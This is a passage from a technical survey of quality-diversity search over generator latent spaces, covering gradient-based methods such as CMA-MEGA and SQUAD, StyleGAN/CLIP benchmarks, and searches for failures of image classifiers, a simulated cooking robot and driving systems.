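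The rules must also be written as linear constraints. This is easy for walking between neighbouring tiles, but Mario's jumps depend on speed and momentum, so Zhang and colleagues suggest approximations such as a maximum gap between platforms. A repaired level can satisfy every rule and still be too hard to play. For photographs, nobody can write down constraints that define a recognizable face. In such cases, the practical choice is still to include validity in the objective or to reject bad outputs with a separate check.

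### Noticing that the search has left the valid region

The norm of a latent vector is the warning sign that takes the least computation to check. Before the search, the user can record the norms of several thousand vectors from the training distribution, then plot the norm of each elite's vector across the archive. Long vectors concentrated at the archive's edges suggest that the search reached those cells by distorting the outputs. When the generator has an encoder, the user can also measure reconstruction error by encoding an output, decoding it again, and comparing the result with the original. Rakicevic and colleagues used the archive's average reconstruction error as a threshold and stopped mutating a policy in the latent space when its error exceeded that threshold.

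The user needs to combine these checks with looking at the outputs. Saving the elites of a few fixed cells at regular intervals makes it easy to spot artefacts that appear as scores rise, such as broken pipes, smeared textures or extra limbs. If the early elites look fine and the later ones don't, the user can stop sooner, take smaller steps or restart from typical vectors.

People should check samples from each region of the final archive's grid, because a single random sample of elites may include few from the sparsely filled edges, where problems are most likely. The judges should see the output and its intended class but not its score or settings, as in the study by Merabishvili and colleagues. Even if all 20 randomly chosen outputs from a region are valid, up to about 14% of the region's outputs could still be invalid at the 95% confidence level. Reporting the share of cells with a valid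 output alongside ordinary coverage prevents distorted outputs from counting as variety.

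## Using gradients and newer forms of the search

The searches described so far use only the outputs of the generator and the scorer. If the generator, scorer and measures are all differentiable networks, a program can also compute how a small change in any latent variable would affect the score and each measure. Searches that use this information can handle latent spaces with thousands of variables, where the covariance matrices of CMA-ME and CMA-MAE become impractical.

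### When gradients are available

The gradient of the objective, ∇f(z), lists how fast the score rises as each latent variable increases. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, computes it by working backwards from the score through the scorer and then the generator. Backpropagation also computes a gradient for each measure. When all these gradients exist, the task is called differentiable quality diversity, a name introduced in Fontaine and Nikolaidis's *Differentiable Quality Diversity* (2021).

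A face generator meets this condition when CLIP provides both the score and the measures. The fingerprint attack does not, because its matcher is hidden. The Mario searches don't either, because a tiny change to a scene's latent vector usually changes no tile, and an agent's progress through a level has no gradient.

### How CMA-MEGA works

CMA-MEGA is the gradient-based counterpart of CMA-ME. It creates each candidate from the current latent vector z by mixing the gradients:

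z′ = z + c₀∇f(z) + c₁∇m₁(z) + … + cₖ∇mₖ(z).

The coefficients determine where the step leads. Broadly, a positive c₀ raises the score, a positive c₁ raises the first measure and a negative c₁ lowers it. The search works as follows:

1. Run the generator on z, compute the score, the measures and all the gradients, and scale each gradient to length 1. Add z to the archive under the usual rule.
2. Draw a batch of coefficient lists from a normal distribution with k + 1 dimensions.
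3. Turn each list into a candidate with the formula, evaluate the candidate and try to add it to the archive.
4. Rank the candidates as CMA-ME does, with those that filled new cells first.
5. Move z by a weighted average of the steps, giving the higher-ranked ones more weight.
6. Update the coefficient distribution with the rules of CMA-ES, so that successful mixtures become more likely.
7. If nothing in the batch changed the archive, restart from a random elite and reset the distribution. Return to step 1.

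CMA-ES now learns only how to mix the gradients. With two measures, its covariance matrix has 6 separate entries regardless of the size of the latent space, whereas CMA-ME's has 131,328 with 512 latent variables. However, every candidate in a batch lies in the small slice of latent space that the current gradients span.

Suppose a generator has three latent variables and the measures are age and hair length. The scaled gradients are (1, 0, 0) for the objective, (0, 1, 0) for age and (0.6, 0, 0.8) for hair length. A batch of three candidates might look like this:

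| Candidate | Coefficients for objective, age, hair | Step | Effect on the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.3, −0.1 | (0.14, 0.30, −0.08) | fills an empty cell |
| B | 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 | (0.28, −0.20, 0.24) | improves on an elite |
| C | 0.3, 0, 0 | (0.30, 0, 0) | none |

If A has a weight of 0.7 and B a weight of 0.3, z moves by (0.182, 0.150, 0.016). The mean of the coefficient distribution moves from zero to (0.17, 0.15, 0.02), so the next batch will tend to raise both the score and the age.

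Candidate A also shows why the coefficients need adapting. Its coefficient for hair length is negative, yet the step slightly increases hair length because the objective's gradient partly points toward longer hair. CMA-MEGA tries different mixtures of the gradients and favours the ones that improve the archive, but it doesn't correct for this overlap.

Scaling the gradients matters because their sizes can differ greatly. In a benchmark with a simulated robot arm, the measures' gradients were about 10,000 times as long as the objective's. Fontaine and Nikolaidis tested scaling on OMG-MEGA, a simpler algorithm that draws its coefficients from a fixed distribution. Coverage on the arm was 44.1% with scaling and 7.0% without.

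### Results on artificial benchmarks

Gradients can help a lot on the sphere benchmark, whose measures are sums of many coordinates. On a version with 1,000 coordinates, CMA-MEGA covered the whole grid in 10,000 iterations. CMA-ME covered 1.2%, and MAP-Elites with the line operator covered 14.3%, which rose to 41.3% with 100 times as many iterations. A version of MAP-Elites that used only the objective's gradient covered 1.7%, while OMG-MEGA covered 92.1%, so most of the gain came from the measures' gradients.

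This benchmark is unusually easy for a gradient method, because the gradient of a sum points in the same direction everywhere within the allowed range. The 1,000-joint robot arm is a better test of whether adapting the coefficients helps. On the arm, CMA-MEGA covered 74.2% of the grid, close to the maximum of about 78.5%, and OMG-MEGA covered 44.1%.

### The 2021 StyleGAN and CLIP benchmark

Fontaine and Nikolaidis also built the first benchmark for gradient-based search of an image generator. The algorithms searched the 512 latent variables of StyleGAN for faces that CLIP matched to "Elon Musk with short hair." The measures were CLIP's scores for "A person with red hair" and "A man with blue eyes." Each algorithm ran for five trials of 10,000 iterations, with batches of 36 and a 200 × 200 archive. A trial took about two hours on one graphics card.

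The table shows the QD-score divided by the number of cells, so 100 would mean that every cell holds an image at the target score. Dividing this value by coverage gives the average score of the elites.

| Algorithm | Coverage | QD-score | Average score of elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 23.15% | 13.88 | 60 |
| MAP-Elites with line operator | 25.73% | 16.54 | 64 |
| CMA-ME | 26.18% | 18.96 | 72 |
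| CMA-MEGA, plain | 8.61% | 5.36 | 62 |
| CMA-MEGA with Adam | 30.73% | 21.82 | 71 |

The plain version did worst, although it had done as well as the Adam version on the artificial benchmarks. In step 5, the plain version moves z by the averaged step, while the Adam version uses Adam, a standard optimizer for neural networks, to adjust the step for each latent variable based on the recent size of that variable's gradient.

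Fontaine and Nikolaidis suspect that the plain version failed because the mapping from StyleGAN's latent space to the CLIP score is ill-conditioned, meaning that the score changes much faster in some directions than in others. A step small enough to avoid overshooting in the steep directions makes little progress in the flat ones. Adam reduces this problem by evening out the step sizes. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

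The results also depended heavily on the settings. Small changes to them made CMA-MEGA and all the gradient-free algorithms stray too far from the centre of the latent space, which produced artefacts and unrealistic faces. To limit this, the researchers tuned each algorithm by hand, choosing the smallest steps that still visibly changed the images within ten iterations. The ranking therefore partly reflects how well they tuned each algorithm.

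The advantage of gradients on this task did not last. In 2023, Fontaine and Nikolaidis ran CMA-MAE, which uses no gradients, with the same prompts, archive and number of iterations. It covered 30.89% of the cells and had a QD-score of 22.10, about the same as CMA-MEGA with Adam. It did slightly better than CMA-MEGA with Adam on two other sets of prompts. CMA-MAE's 50-iteration restart rule may have helped. Still, gradients don't seem to be necessary for searching 512 latent variables.

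### A larger latent space

StyleGAN models use a latent code at each of 18 levels of detail, from the overall shape of the face to fine texture. The 2021 benchmark repeated the same 512 numbers at every level. For their harder benchmark on StyleGAN2, Fontaine and Nikolaidis let the search change each level's code separately, which gives 18 × 512 = 9,216 variables and finer control over the image.

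The objective was how well an image matched the prompt "A photo of the face of Tom Cruise," according to CLIP. Pairs of opposing prompts measured age and hair length. The scorer averaged its results over 32 random crops of each image to make CLIP's scores and gradients less erratic. A penalty discouraged latent vectors far from those StyleGAN2 normally uses, and each run started from the best of 512 random images.

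CMA-MAEGA adds the acceptance thresholds of CMA-MAE to CMA-MEGA. Over five runs, it covered 18.62% of the cells with a QD-score of 11.51, compared with 14.91% and 9.17 for CMA-MEGA. The thresholds increased coverage, but the elites' average score was about 62 with both algorithms.

MAP-Elites covered at most 8.8% of the cells in this test, so the gap between gradient-based and gradient-free search was much larger than in the 2021 benchmark. But MAP-Elites doesn't learn search directions, and the test did not include CMA-ME or CMA-MAE. It therefore doesn't show whether a more adaptive gradient-free method could have matched the gradient-based ones.

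### Soft Quality-Diversity

CMA-MEGA uses gradients to propose candidates, but the archive itself still has no useful gradient. Its coverage stays the same while an output moves within a cell and can change abruptly when the output crosses a boundary. Cells also become very large when there are many measures, a problem that Discount Model Search addresses without gradients.

Soft Quality-Diversity, from Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, replaces the cells with a smooth score. Each output is like a lamp in the space of measures. Its brightness is its objective value, and its light fades with distance. The value at any point s comes from whichever output is brightest there:

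v(s) = maxₙ f(zₙ) exp(−‖s − m(zₙ)‖² / 2σ²).

The Soft QD score is the integral of v over the whole space of measures, where σ sets how quickly an output's effect on v fades with distance. Adding an output never lowers the score. As σ approaches zero, the score becomes proportional to the ordinary QD-score on a very fine archive.

Because this integral is hard to compute, the search algorithm, SQUAD, maximizes a lower bound instead. Apart from a constant factor, the bound is

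Σ f(zₙ) − Σ √(f(zᵢ)f(zⱼ)) exp(−‖m(zᵢ) − m(zⱼ)‖² / γ²),

where the second sum covers every pair of outputs and γ² = 8σ². The first sum rewards quality, and the second penalizes outputs with similar measures. Suppose two images both score 0.8. If their measures are identical, the total is 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8, so the duplicate adds nothing. If they are a distance γ apart, the total is about 1.31, and at 2γ it is 1.59, almost the full value of both.

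SQUAD starts with a random population of fixed size. In each round, it finds the nearest neighbours of each output, computes the gradient of the bound and uses Adam to move the latent vectors. It leaves out distant pairs because their penalty is close to zero. The penalty also depends on the outputs' scores, so poor outputs repel each other only weakly and tend to improve before they spread out.

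The bound is inaccurate when many outputs cluster together, because it ignores triple overlaps. For three identical images that each score 1, it gives 3 − 3 = 0, although the true value is 1. The error shrinks as the population spreads out. The formula also assumes that the measures have no upper or lower limits. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis therefore convert each measure m between 0 and 1 to log(m/(1 − m)), and they found this step critical to the algorithm's success.

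The user still has to choose γ. In a test where the task was to arrange coloured circles to reproduce a picture, raising γ² increased diversity and lowered the average score. With a suitable γ, SQUAD's images scored 83.4 on average, compared with 74.8 for CMA-MAEGA's, and coverage was almost equal.

### Quality-diversity as multi-objective optimization

Lin and colleagues keep the idea of fading influence but replace the repulsion between outputs with attraction to fixed targets. They spread a large number of target points over the space of measures, for example 10,000. For a target s, an output z is worth

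f(z) exp(−‖s − m(z)‖² / γ²).

Each target is a separate objective, and no single output can satisfy them all. The search therefore optimizes a much smaller set of outputs together and scores each target by the best output for it. One version maximizes the sum over all targets, which approximates the Soft QD score. Another focuses on the target that the set currently serves worst, to avoid neglecting any region.

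Taking only the best output for each target causes a problem for gradients. An output that is best for no target has no gradient and stays where it is. The remedy is a smooth maximum,

μ log Σ exp(aₙ/μ),

where aₙ is the value of output n for a target and μ controls the smoothing. If two outputs are worth 0.8 and 0.7 and μ is 0.1, the better one receives 73% of the gradient and the other 27%. With an ordinary maximum, the split would be 100% and 0%. This change made a large difference on StyleGAN2, where coverage was 12.5% for the smoothed sum and only 2.8% for the version without smoothing.

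### How the newer methods compare

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis tested SQUAD on the Tom Cruise task and on a harder one, generating photos of a detective from a noir film that varied in seven measures, including pose, facial expression and hair colour. Lin and colleagues ran their own methods on both tasks and took the figures for the other methods from the SQUAD paper. All figures are averages over five runs. Sep-CMA-MAE is a gradient-free form of CMA-MAE that approximates the covariance matrix by its diagonal. Dominated Novelty Search is a recent variant of novelty search.

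| Method | Coverage, 2 measures | QD-score in thousands, 2 measures | Coverage, 7 measures | QD-score in thousands, 7 measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQUAD | 32.4% | 13.41 | 6.0% | 2.55 |
| CMA-MEGA | 19.7% | 8.70 | 0.6% | 0.27 |
| CMA-MAEGA | 15.9% | 6.82 | 0.9% | 0.39 |
| Multi-objective, smoothed sum | 12.5% | 6.26 | 3.7% | 3.08 |
| Multi-objective, smoothed worst target | 11.5% | 7.38 | 3.6% | 2.95 |
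| Sep-CMA-MAE | 0.4% | −0.59 | 0.2% | 0.02 |
| Dominated Novelty Search | 10.2% | −9.31 | 10.2% | −11.27 |

These figures can't be compared with those from 2023. The earlier benchmark used a 200 × 200 grid and divided the QD-score by the number of cells. The later papers assign each output to the nearest of a fixed set of points and report the total QD-score. CMA-MAEGA was ahead of CMA-MEGA in 2023 but is behind it here. The best learning rate for CMA-MAEGA's thresholds depends on the number of cells, so the new archive may partly explain the reversal.

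In the table, SQUAD is clearly the best method for two measures. Its lead comes from coverage, since its QD-score per filled cell is slightly lower than CMA-MEGA's. The Sep-CMA-MAE result also helps answer the question the 2023 comparison left open. An adaptive gradient-free search could barely explore this latent space, at least with a diagonal matrix.

The result for seven measures is less clear. The multi-objective methods have the highest QD-scores, but the QD-score counts only the best output in each cell. Lin and colleagues also report a quality-weighted diversity score, which multiplies a population's average objective value by an estimate of how many distinct groups it contains. Dividing this score by the estimate gives an average objective value of about 12 for the smoothed sum and 83 for SQUAD, so the multi-objective population contains many poor images alongside its good elites.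 SQUAD is safer for someone who will use the whole population, while the multi-objective methods suit someone who will keep only the elites.

Dominated Novelty Search filled the most cells on the seven-measure task, but its QD-score was strongly negative.

All these image benchmarks use StyleGAN models, which produce an image in one pass. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it over many steps, so an exact gradient has to pass back through every step, which takes much more time and memory. Ding and colleagues searched Stable Diffusion with MAP-Elites, which doesn't need gradients. It remains unclear whether CMA-MEGA or SQUAD would be worth the extra computation on such a model.

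### Choosing between black-box and gradient search

A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, and CMA-MEGA needs one for the objective and one for each measure. With two measures and batches of 36, an iteration takes the equivalent of about 37 + 3 × 2 = 43 forward passes, compared with 36 for CMA-ME. CMA-MEGA adds little computation because it computes gradients only at z and reuses them for the whole batch. OMG-MEGA needs gradients for every candidate, which takes the equivalent of about 36 × 7 = 252 forward passes, and Fontaine and Nikolaidis left it out of the StyleGAN test for this reason. SQUAD combines the score and measures into one number, so it needs only one backward pass per output, but it must do this for every output in every round. Comparisons between these methods should therefore use equal computing time, not equal numbers of iterations.

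Gradients help most when there are thousands of latent variables. With a few hundred or fewer, CMA-MAE is a good first choice even if gradients are available. Its covariance matrix captures how the latent variables interact, so it works better in ill-conditioned spaces. Fontaine and Nikolaidis say this is why CMA-MAE did better than CMA-MEGA and CMA-MAEGA on the original StyleGAN. They consider StyleGAN2's latent space better conditioned and so better suited to gradients. For images, the version of CMA-MEGA with Adam is the better choice.

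**Adversarial outputs.** The gradient of a learned scorer points in the direction that raises the score fastest, whether or not that improves the image. Fontaine and Nikolaidis found that some intermediate images from their 2021 runs looked better than the final ones but had lower CLIP scores, and concluded that the search was overfitting to CLIP. With the objective "A photo of Beyonce", four of the five runs ended with significant artefacts. CLIP gave high scores to poor images far outside the normal latent range, and these replaced better images in the archive.

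Gradients can also exploit errors in the measures. In a search for images of Jennifer Lopez, the measure "A small child" was meant to vary her age, but the search put an older-looking face on a younger-looking head. When the researchers replaced that measure with "A frowning person", the search found convincing younger faces. StyleGAN could therefore produce such faces, and CLIP could recognize them, but the original measure had led the search to other images.

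The gradient-free searches on StyleGAN also drifted into poor images, so these problems are not unique to gradients. Gradients probably make them worse, because the search can follow them directly toward a higher mistaken score, but no experiment here measured the difference. The latent space limits the damage because the search can't change pixels freely, though it has more freedom with 9,216 variables than with 512. Averaging CLIP's score over random crops also helps, because an image then needs mistakenly high scores in many crops at once. The penalties and projections that limit drift are still needed, as is a check of the final images with a model whose gradients the search did not use.

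## Searching for failures of classifiers and agents

A user can test a system by running the same search with an objective that gives higher scores to scenarios in which the system does worse. Each cell of the archive then holds the worst case found for one combination of measures, such as the layout of a room and the behaviour of a person in it. The difficult part is defining failure, because the easiest way to make any system fail is to give it an impossible task.

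### Why raw failure is a poor objective

A search for kitchens where a robot and a person perform badly at cooking soup together can find ones that make the task impossible or slow without revealing a fault in the robot's program. A kitchen with no reachable stove gets the highest possible score. Generate-and-repair removes kitchens like this, but it leaves those where the task is only slow, for instance because the onions are far from the stove.

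A better objective compares the tested system with a baseline that has more information in the same scenario:

f(z) = P_baseline(z) − P_tested(z),

where P is performance. The gap is large only if the baseline did well, which proves that the scenario was solvable. With invented performance values between 0 and 1, three kitchens might score as follows:

| Kitchen | Baseline | Tested robot | Raw failure (1 − P_tested) | Gap |
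|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove out of reach | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Onions far from stove | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Narrow corridor | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Raw failure favours the impossible kitchen, while the gap favours the corridor, where the robot could have done much better.

The gap only measures failures that the extra information would have prevented. If the baseline and the tested robot share a faulty path planner, both do badly and the gap stays near zero. Computing the gap also doubles the number of simulations. The gap is negative when the tested robot does better than the baseline, so negative values should be set to zero before calculating a QD-score.

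### The Overcooked experiment

In *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination*, Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues (2021) used this kind of objective in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. A robot and a simulated human have 100 time steps to deliver two soups. For each soup, they put three onions in a pot one at a time, wait ten steps, put the soup on a dish and carry it to a serving counter.

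The researchers built 77 kitchens based on levels from the commercial games, added mirror images to get 308, and trained a GAN on them. The GAN turns 32 latent variables into a kitchen of 15 by 10 tiles. A mixed-integer program then repairs the kitchen so that both players can reach everything they need. CMA-ME searched the latent space with five improvement emitters and batches of 37. Each search evaluated 10,000 kitchens and took 12 to 18 hours on 120 processors.

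The simulated human follows fixed rules that always pick the most urgent subtask, such as fetching an onion, regardless of what the robot is doing. The tested robot infers that subtask from the human's movements. It keeps a probability for each possible subtask, raises it for those the human moves towards, and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. This planning method, called QMDP, assumes that the robot will know the human's subtask from the next step on, so the robot never acts just to find out. The baseline robot observes the subtask directly.

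The performance score combines the number of soups delivered with the time left at each delivery. If the team delivers soups at steps 20 and 60, the score is 24,080, where 2 is the number of soups, 40 is the number of steps left after the second delivery, and 80 is the number left after the first. Delivering a second soup therefore always adds more to the score than delivering the first one sooner. The program then rescales the score to between 0 and 1.

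Three measures described how the players shared the work: the robot's count minus the human's for onions, plates and soups. When the players block each other, the simulator makes both move at random until they are free, so results vary between games. Fontaine and colleagues therefore simulated each kitchen 50 times and used medians. With averages, a kitchen where the robot does everything in half of the games and nothing in the other half would look like one with an even split.

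### Two edge cases

The search found kitchens where the team with the tested robot failed to complete the task. Fontaine and colleagues describe two of them.

In one kitchen, the human picks up an onion just as the robot puts the third onion in the pot. No pot has room for another, so the human follows its rules and goes to wait at the full pot, where it blocks the robot.

In the other kitchen, the two players get stuck in a narrow corridor in front of an onion dispenser. The human has to get past the robot to fetch a dish, but one of the human's random moves takes it back towards the onions. The robot wrongly infers that the human wants an onion, so it doesn't back out of the way.

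The first case is mainly a fault in the simulated human, whose designers had not considered what it should do with a spare onion. The second shows a real weakness in the robot, which treats every movement as evidence of intent, even a random one. A gap objective can't separate the two kinds of fault, because a badly designed human may cause more trouble for one robot than for the other. Someone has to watch the games to tell which occurred.

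### Noise in the human's behaviour

A failure that depends on exact timing may disappear when the human acts slightly differently. Fontaine and colleagues replaced a share of the human's actions with random ones and measured each kitchen again. The table gives the rank correlation between the kitchens' original and new positions in the archive of failures. A value of 1 would mean the kitchens kept their order.

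| Random human actions | Onions | Plates | Soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 5% | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

Even without added noise, the correlations are below 1 because stuck players make random moves to get free. The onion measure is the most reliable because one player consistently blocks the other's way to the dispenser in the most extreme kitchens. With just 10% random actions, the number of soups each player delivers only roughly indicates where a kitchen belongs.

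This test covers the measures but not the objective. Noise could remove a kitchen's performance gap without changing its division of work, or the reverse. A developer would also need to recompute the gap under noise to find out which failures are robust.

### The study with people

Fontaine and colleagues then had 27 people play online with the tested robot. Each person played in 12 kitchens from the archives, three for each of four outcomes predicted by the simulation: an even division of work, an uneven division, smooth teamwork and poor teamwork.

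Most of the predicted differences appeared. The players' counts of onions and soups differed more in the "uneven" kitchens (p < 0.001 and p = 0.01), but the difference for plates was not significant. Both players were active at the same time for more of the game in the "smooth" kitchens (p < 0.001).

The time players spent stuck did not differ significantly, because people quickly gave way to the robot. Someone who steps aside at once may never trigger the corridor failure, which begins with two players blocking each other. The study supports the archive's measures as predictions about people, but it did not test whether people run into the same failures as the simulated human. One participant praised the robot for standing aside in a narrow passage, while others complained that it sometimes blocked their way.

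### Random search and direct search over tiles

An appendix compares CMA-ME with random sampling of the GAN's latent space. It used kitchens that maximize performance, with two measures of teamwork: the share of time both players are active and the time they are stuck. In one run of 10,000 evaluations, CMA-ME filled 624 cells, 11% more than the 563 filled by random search. Over five runs each, CMA-ME's advantage in coverage was statistically significant (p = 0.013) and was more visible after 50,000 evaluations.

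This lead is much smaller than on the Mario scenes, where CMA-ME filled almost twice as many cells as random sampling. The extra kitchens often had narrow corridors with dead ends, which are rare in random samples. These kitchens may be especially useful for testing, because one of the two edge cases happened in a corridor. But the comparison did not use the gap objective, so it doesn't show how many more failures CMA-ME finds.

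Fontaine and colleagues also tried a search without a latent space. MAP-Elites picked a stored kitchen, replaced 20 random tiles and repaired the result. The two kitchens they show from this search have empty rooms and lack the partial symmetry of human-made ones. They report no coverage figure for this search, so the comparison supports the GAN only on style. Style matters because a developer has less reason to fix a failure in a kitchen that nobody would build.

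### What counts as a failure of an image classifier

For an image classifier, people can serve as the better-informed baseline. An image is valid if people recognize it as something the classifier should handle, such as a digit. It is label-preserving if they still see the class the search started from. A wrong answer is a clear failure only if both conditions hold. A digit that looks halfway between a 4 and a 9 is valid, but neither answer is plainly wrong.

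*SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder for images that change a classifier's answer. Its genetic algorithm encodes a real test image, adds noise to make a population of latent vectors, and combines and mutates them. It rejects every image that leaves the classifier's answer unchanged. From the rest, it selects those closest to the original in latent space, so each run ends with one image just across a decision boundary.

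Kang and colleagues judged validity by eye. In a simpler test, searches over pixels and over latent vectors reached similar scores, but the pixel search produced something like static while the latent search produced a digit. To check that the evolved images were near a boundary, the team randomly switched off parts of the classifier and measured how much its predictions varied. On MNIST digits, this variation was 0.75 for evolved images and 0.14 for ordinary test images. This confirms that the evolved images are hard for the classifier but doesn't show that it misclassifies them.

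They also searched for images on which two classifiers disagree. Like the gap objective, this compares two systems on the same input. If the image has a single correct label, at least one classifier must be wrong, but without a more reliable classifier as the baseline, a person has to look at the image to tell which.

A third use of SINVAD is to find weak spots by counting how often the search can turn one class into another. When Kang and colleagues deliberately mixed up the labels of 0s and 1s in the training data, this success rate rose well before the error rate on the ordinary test set did. The success rate is useful even when the individual images are ambiguous.

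### Mimicry

*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weissl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) introduces Mimicry, a tool that searches for images near a classifier's boundary between two classes. Mimicry generates one image with StyleGAN, then another from the class that the classifier ranks second for the first image. It blends the two latent codes separately at each level of detail, so the result can take its shape from one image and its colours from the other. A genetic algorithm searches for blending weights that make the classifier's confidence in the two classes as equal as possible.

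Online assessors judged ten images per method for each dataset, and each dataset had about 20 usable responses. "Recognizable" in the table means that an assessor saw any of the possible classes in the image.

| Dataset | Recognizable, Mimicry | Recognizable, SINVAD | Original class, Mimicry | Original class, SINVAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 96.5% | 79.0% | 46.0% | 36.0% |
| Fashion MNIST clothing | 94.4% | 75.7% | 41.7% | 27.2% |
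| SVHN house numbers | 86.5% | 67.3% | 24.0% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10 objects and animals | 80.3% | 58.9% | 47.0% | 25.5% |
| ImageNet, ten animal classes | 71.1% | 70.7% | 18.8% | 24.3% |

Mimicry's images were more recognizable on the four simpler datasets, though ten images per method is a small sample. On ImageNet, SINVAD mostly blurred the original image but left enough detail for people to identify the animal. Mimicry's blends of two animals were often harder to name.

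People usually did not see the original class in Mimicry's images. That is acceptable for studying the boundary between two classes, but most of these images would be weak evidence of an error. Some do not show an error at all, since the classifier may still favour the correct class in a near-tie. Mimicry was also much slower than SINVAD, taking about 79 seconds per 15,000 predictions on MNIST compared with about 3.

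### How many misclassifications are real failures

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, ran the same genetic search over the latent spaces of three types of generator. Each search started from one correctly classified image and tried to reduce the classifier's confidence in the expected class, stopping at the first misclassification. To limit drift, the search kept each latent variable within the range seen in training.

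Two of the 364 assessors then judged each misclassified image. The table shows how many were both valid and label-preserving at the larger of two mutation sizes.

| Images | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| SVHN house numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet teddy bears | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
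| ImageNet pizzas | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

Of the 1,104 misclassifications, 363 (33%) passed both checks. The true share may be somewhat higher, because images counted as not passing if the two assessors disagreed about their validity. Still, reporting all 1,104 as failures would overstate the number of clear errors about threefold. On house numbers, the diffusion model caused the most misclassifications but the fewest confirmed failures.

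GANs did best on the digits and house numbers, and the diffusion model on the more complex photographs. Maryam and colleagues report that the diffusion model's advantage over GANs on CIFAR-10 was up to 32 times, but their own counts of 37 and 5 give a ratio of about seven. The diffusion model took about 1.9 seconds to generate a CIFAR-10 image, roughly a thousand times as long as the GAN.

Keeping latent vectors within the training range did not guarantee valid images. Truncation can help. Merabishvili and colleagues show a case in which truncating the latent vector made an unrecognizable image valid and changed the classifier's prediction.

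### Tracing a failure to one feature

None of these methods identifies the cause of a failure, because they change many features at once. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, instead change one feature at a time. Their tool, Detect, works on StyleGAN's style channels, which are internal values that each tend to control one visible attribute, such as eyebrow shape or lighting. There are 9,088 of them in the generator they used for faces. For a classifier that looks for glasses, the method works like this:

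1. Generate a face and use gradients to find the channels that most affect the classifier's output for "glasses".
2. Change each of these channels separately, and keep those that reduce the output by more than 40%.
3. Give a vision-language model the original face, the changed face and a map of the difference, and ask whether the glasses changed.
4. If they did not, record the channel as spurious, meaning that the classifier relies on something irrelevant. If they did, adjust the channel until the classifier's answer flips, and have the vision-language model relabel the image.

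A failure in step 4 is a large loss of confidence after an irrelevant change, even if the answer is still correct. Chen and colleagues chose the vision-language model by comparing several models with human annotators' judgements.

Two classifiers, a ResNet50 and a vision transformer called SWAG, had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs (99.70% and 99.17%), which did not show how differently they responded to spurious changes. Among the changes that strongly affected the output, 21% were spurious for ResNet50 (86 of 415) and 67% for SWAG (113 of 168). ResNet50 reacted to details such as eyebrow height and clothing, while SWAG reacted to face width and lighting.

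Chen and colleagues then retrained the last layer of ResNet50 on a mixture of real photographs and relabelled images from Detect. Accuracy on held-out generated images rose from 93.5% to 100%, and accuracy on real photographs stayed at 99.7%. But the training and held-out generated images came from the same process, so this doesn't show that the classifier became robust to other changes.

Of the classifier tests discussed here, Detect comes closest to counting distinct weaknesses, because it groups failures by the feature that caused them. The count is approximate because several channels can affect the same attribute, and because Detect can miss a weakness that appears only when two changes occur together, such as dim light and thin frames. The method also works best with access to the classifier's gradients. A version without them took 140 seconds to screen the channels instead of about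 6, and the channels it chose had much less effect.

SINVAD, Mimicry, Detect and the genetic search of Maryam and colleagues do not use a quality-diversity archive. Each run develops one starting image into a failure or, with Detect, into one variant per feature. Mimicry rewards novelty in the blending weights, not in the images. DeepHyperion, an older tool that Weissl and colleagues mention, uses MAP-Elites to map a classifier's failures, but it changes an explicit model of the input instead of a latent vector.

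### Recent tests of vehicles and robots

Recent work on driving systems also looks for varied failures, usually by searching scenario conditions directly. In *From Particles to Perils*, Liang, Cheng and Chen (2026) warn that genetic algorithms often settle on a few types of failure and miss others. Their method, PToP, moves a group of starting conditions towards higher risk while pushing similar ones apart, much as SQUAD spreads out its images. They tested it in the CARLA driving simulator on two industry-grade driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, and on an end-to-end system. Compared with existing methods, it increased the rate of safety violations by up to 27.68%, scenario diversity by 9.6% and map coverage by 16.78%.

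Another approach is to group the failures after the search. *Dynasto* (2026) describes a driving test that discards invalid failures, removes duplicates and clusters the rest. The researchers then watch videos of the clusters. Typical patterns include unsafe lane changes and the tested car failing to brake. Searching over initial conditions, in addition to training an adversary to provoke failures, revealed about 22% more clusters. A genetic algorithm found slightly more clusters than random search, but the difference was not statistically significant.

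*DreamTest* (2026) reports that predicting failures more accurately can reduce the variety of failures found. The method tests agents by searching with a learned model of the environment, then confirms 50 candidates in the real simulator. It generally found more types of failure than the alternatives. On a road-driving task, however, its genetic search seemed to get stuck in one dense region of failures, while less accurate models may have let the search leave that region and find others. Simply ranking candidates instead avoided this problem.

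These three studies show that variety has become a goal in testing, but none of them runs quality-diversity search over a generator's latent space. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) applies quality-diversity search to environments for robot policies that act on images and instructions. The Overcooked experiment remains the most detailed test of latent space illumination on an agent's failures, with only two failures explained in depth.

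### Reading an archive of failures

An archive helps a developer see which conditions a failure depends on. Nikolaidis gives the hypothetical example of a robot arm that puts a pot back on the stove after a person has emptied it. In a home where the stove is far from the sink, the person forgets to pour out the boiling water, and the robot drops the heavy pot at full stretch. An archive that used the person's reliability and the distance to the stove as measures could show that the failure needs both a forgetful person and a long reach. A list of dropped pots would not show this, because it leaves out the cases where the robot succeeded.

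The archive also limits repetition, because it keeps only one dropped pot per cell, although the same failure can still fill a whole row.

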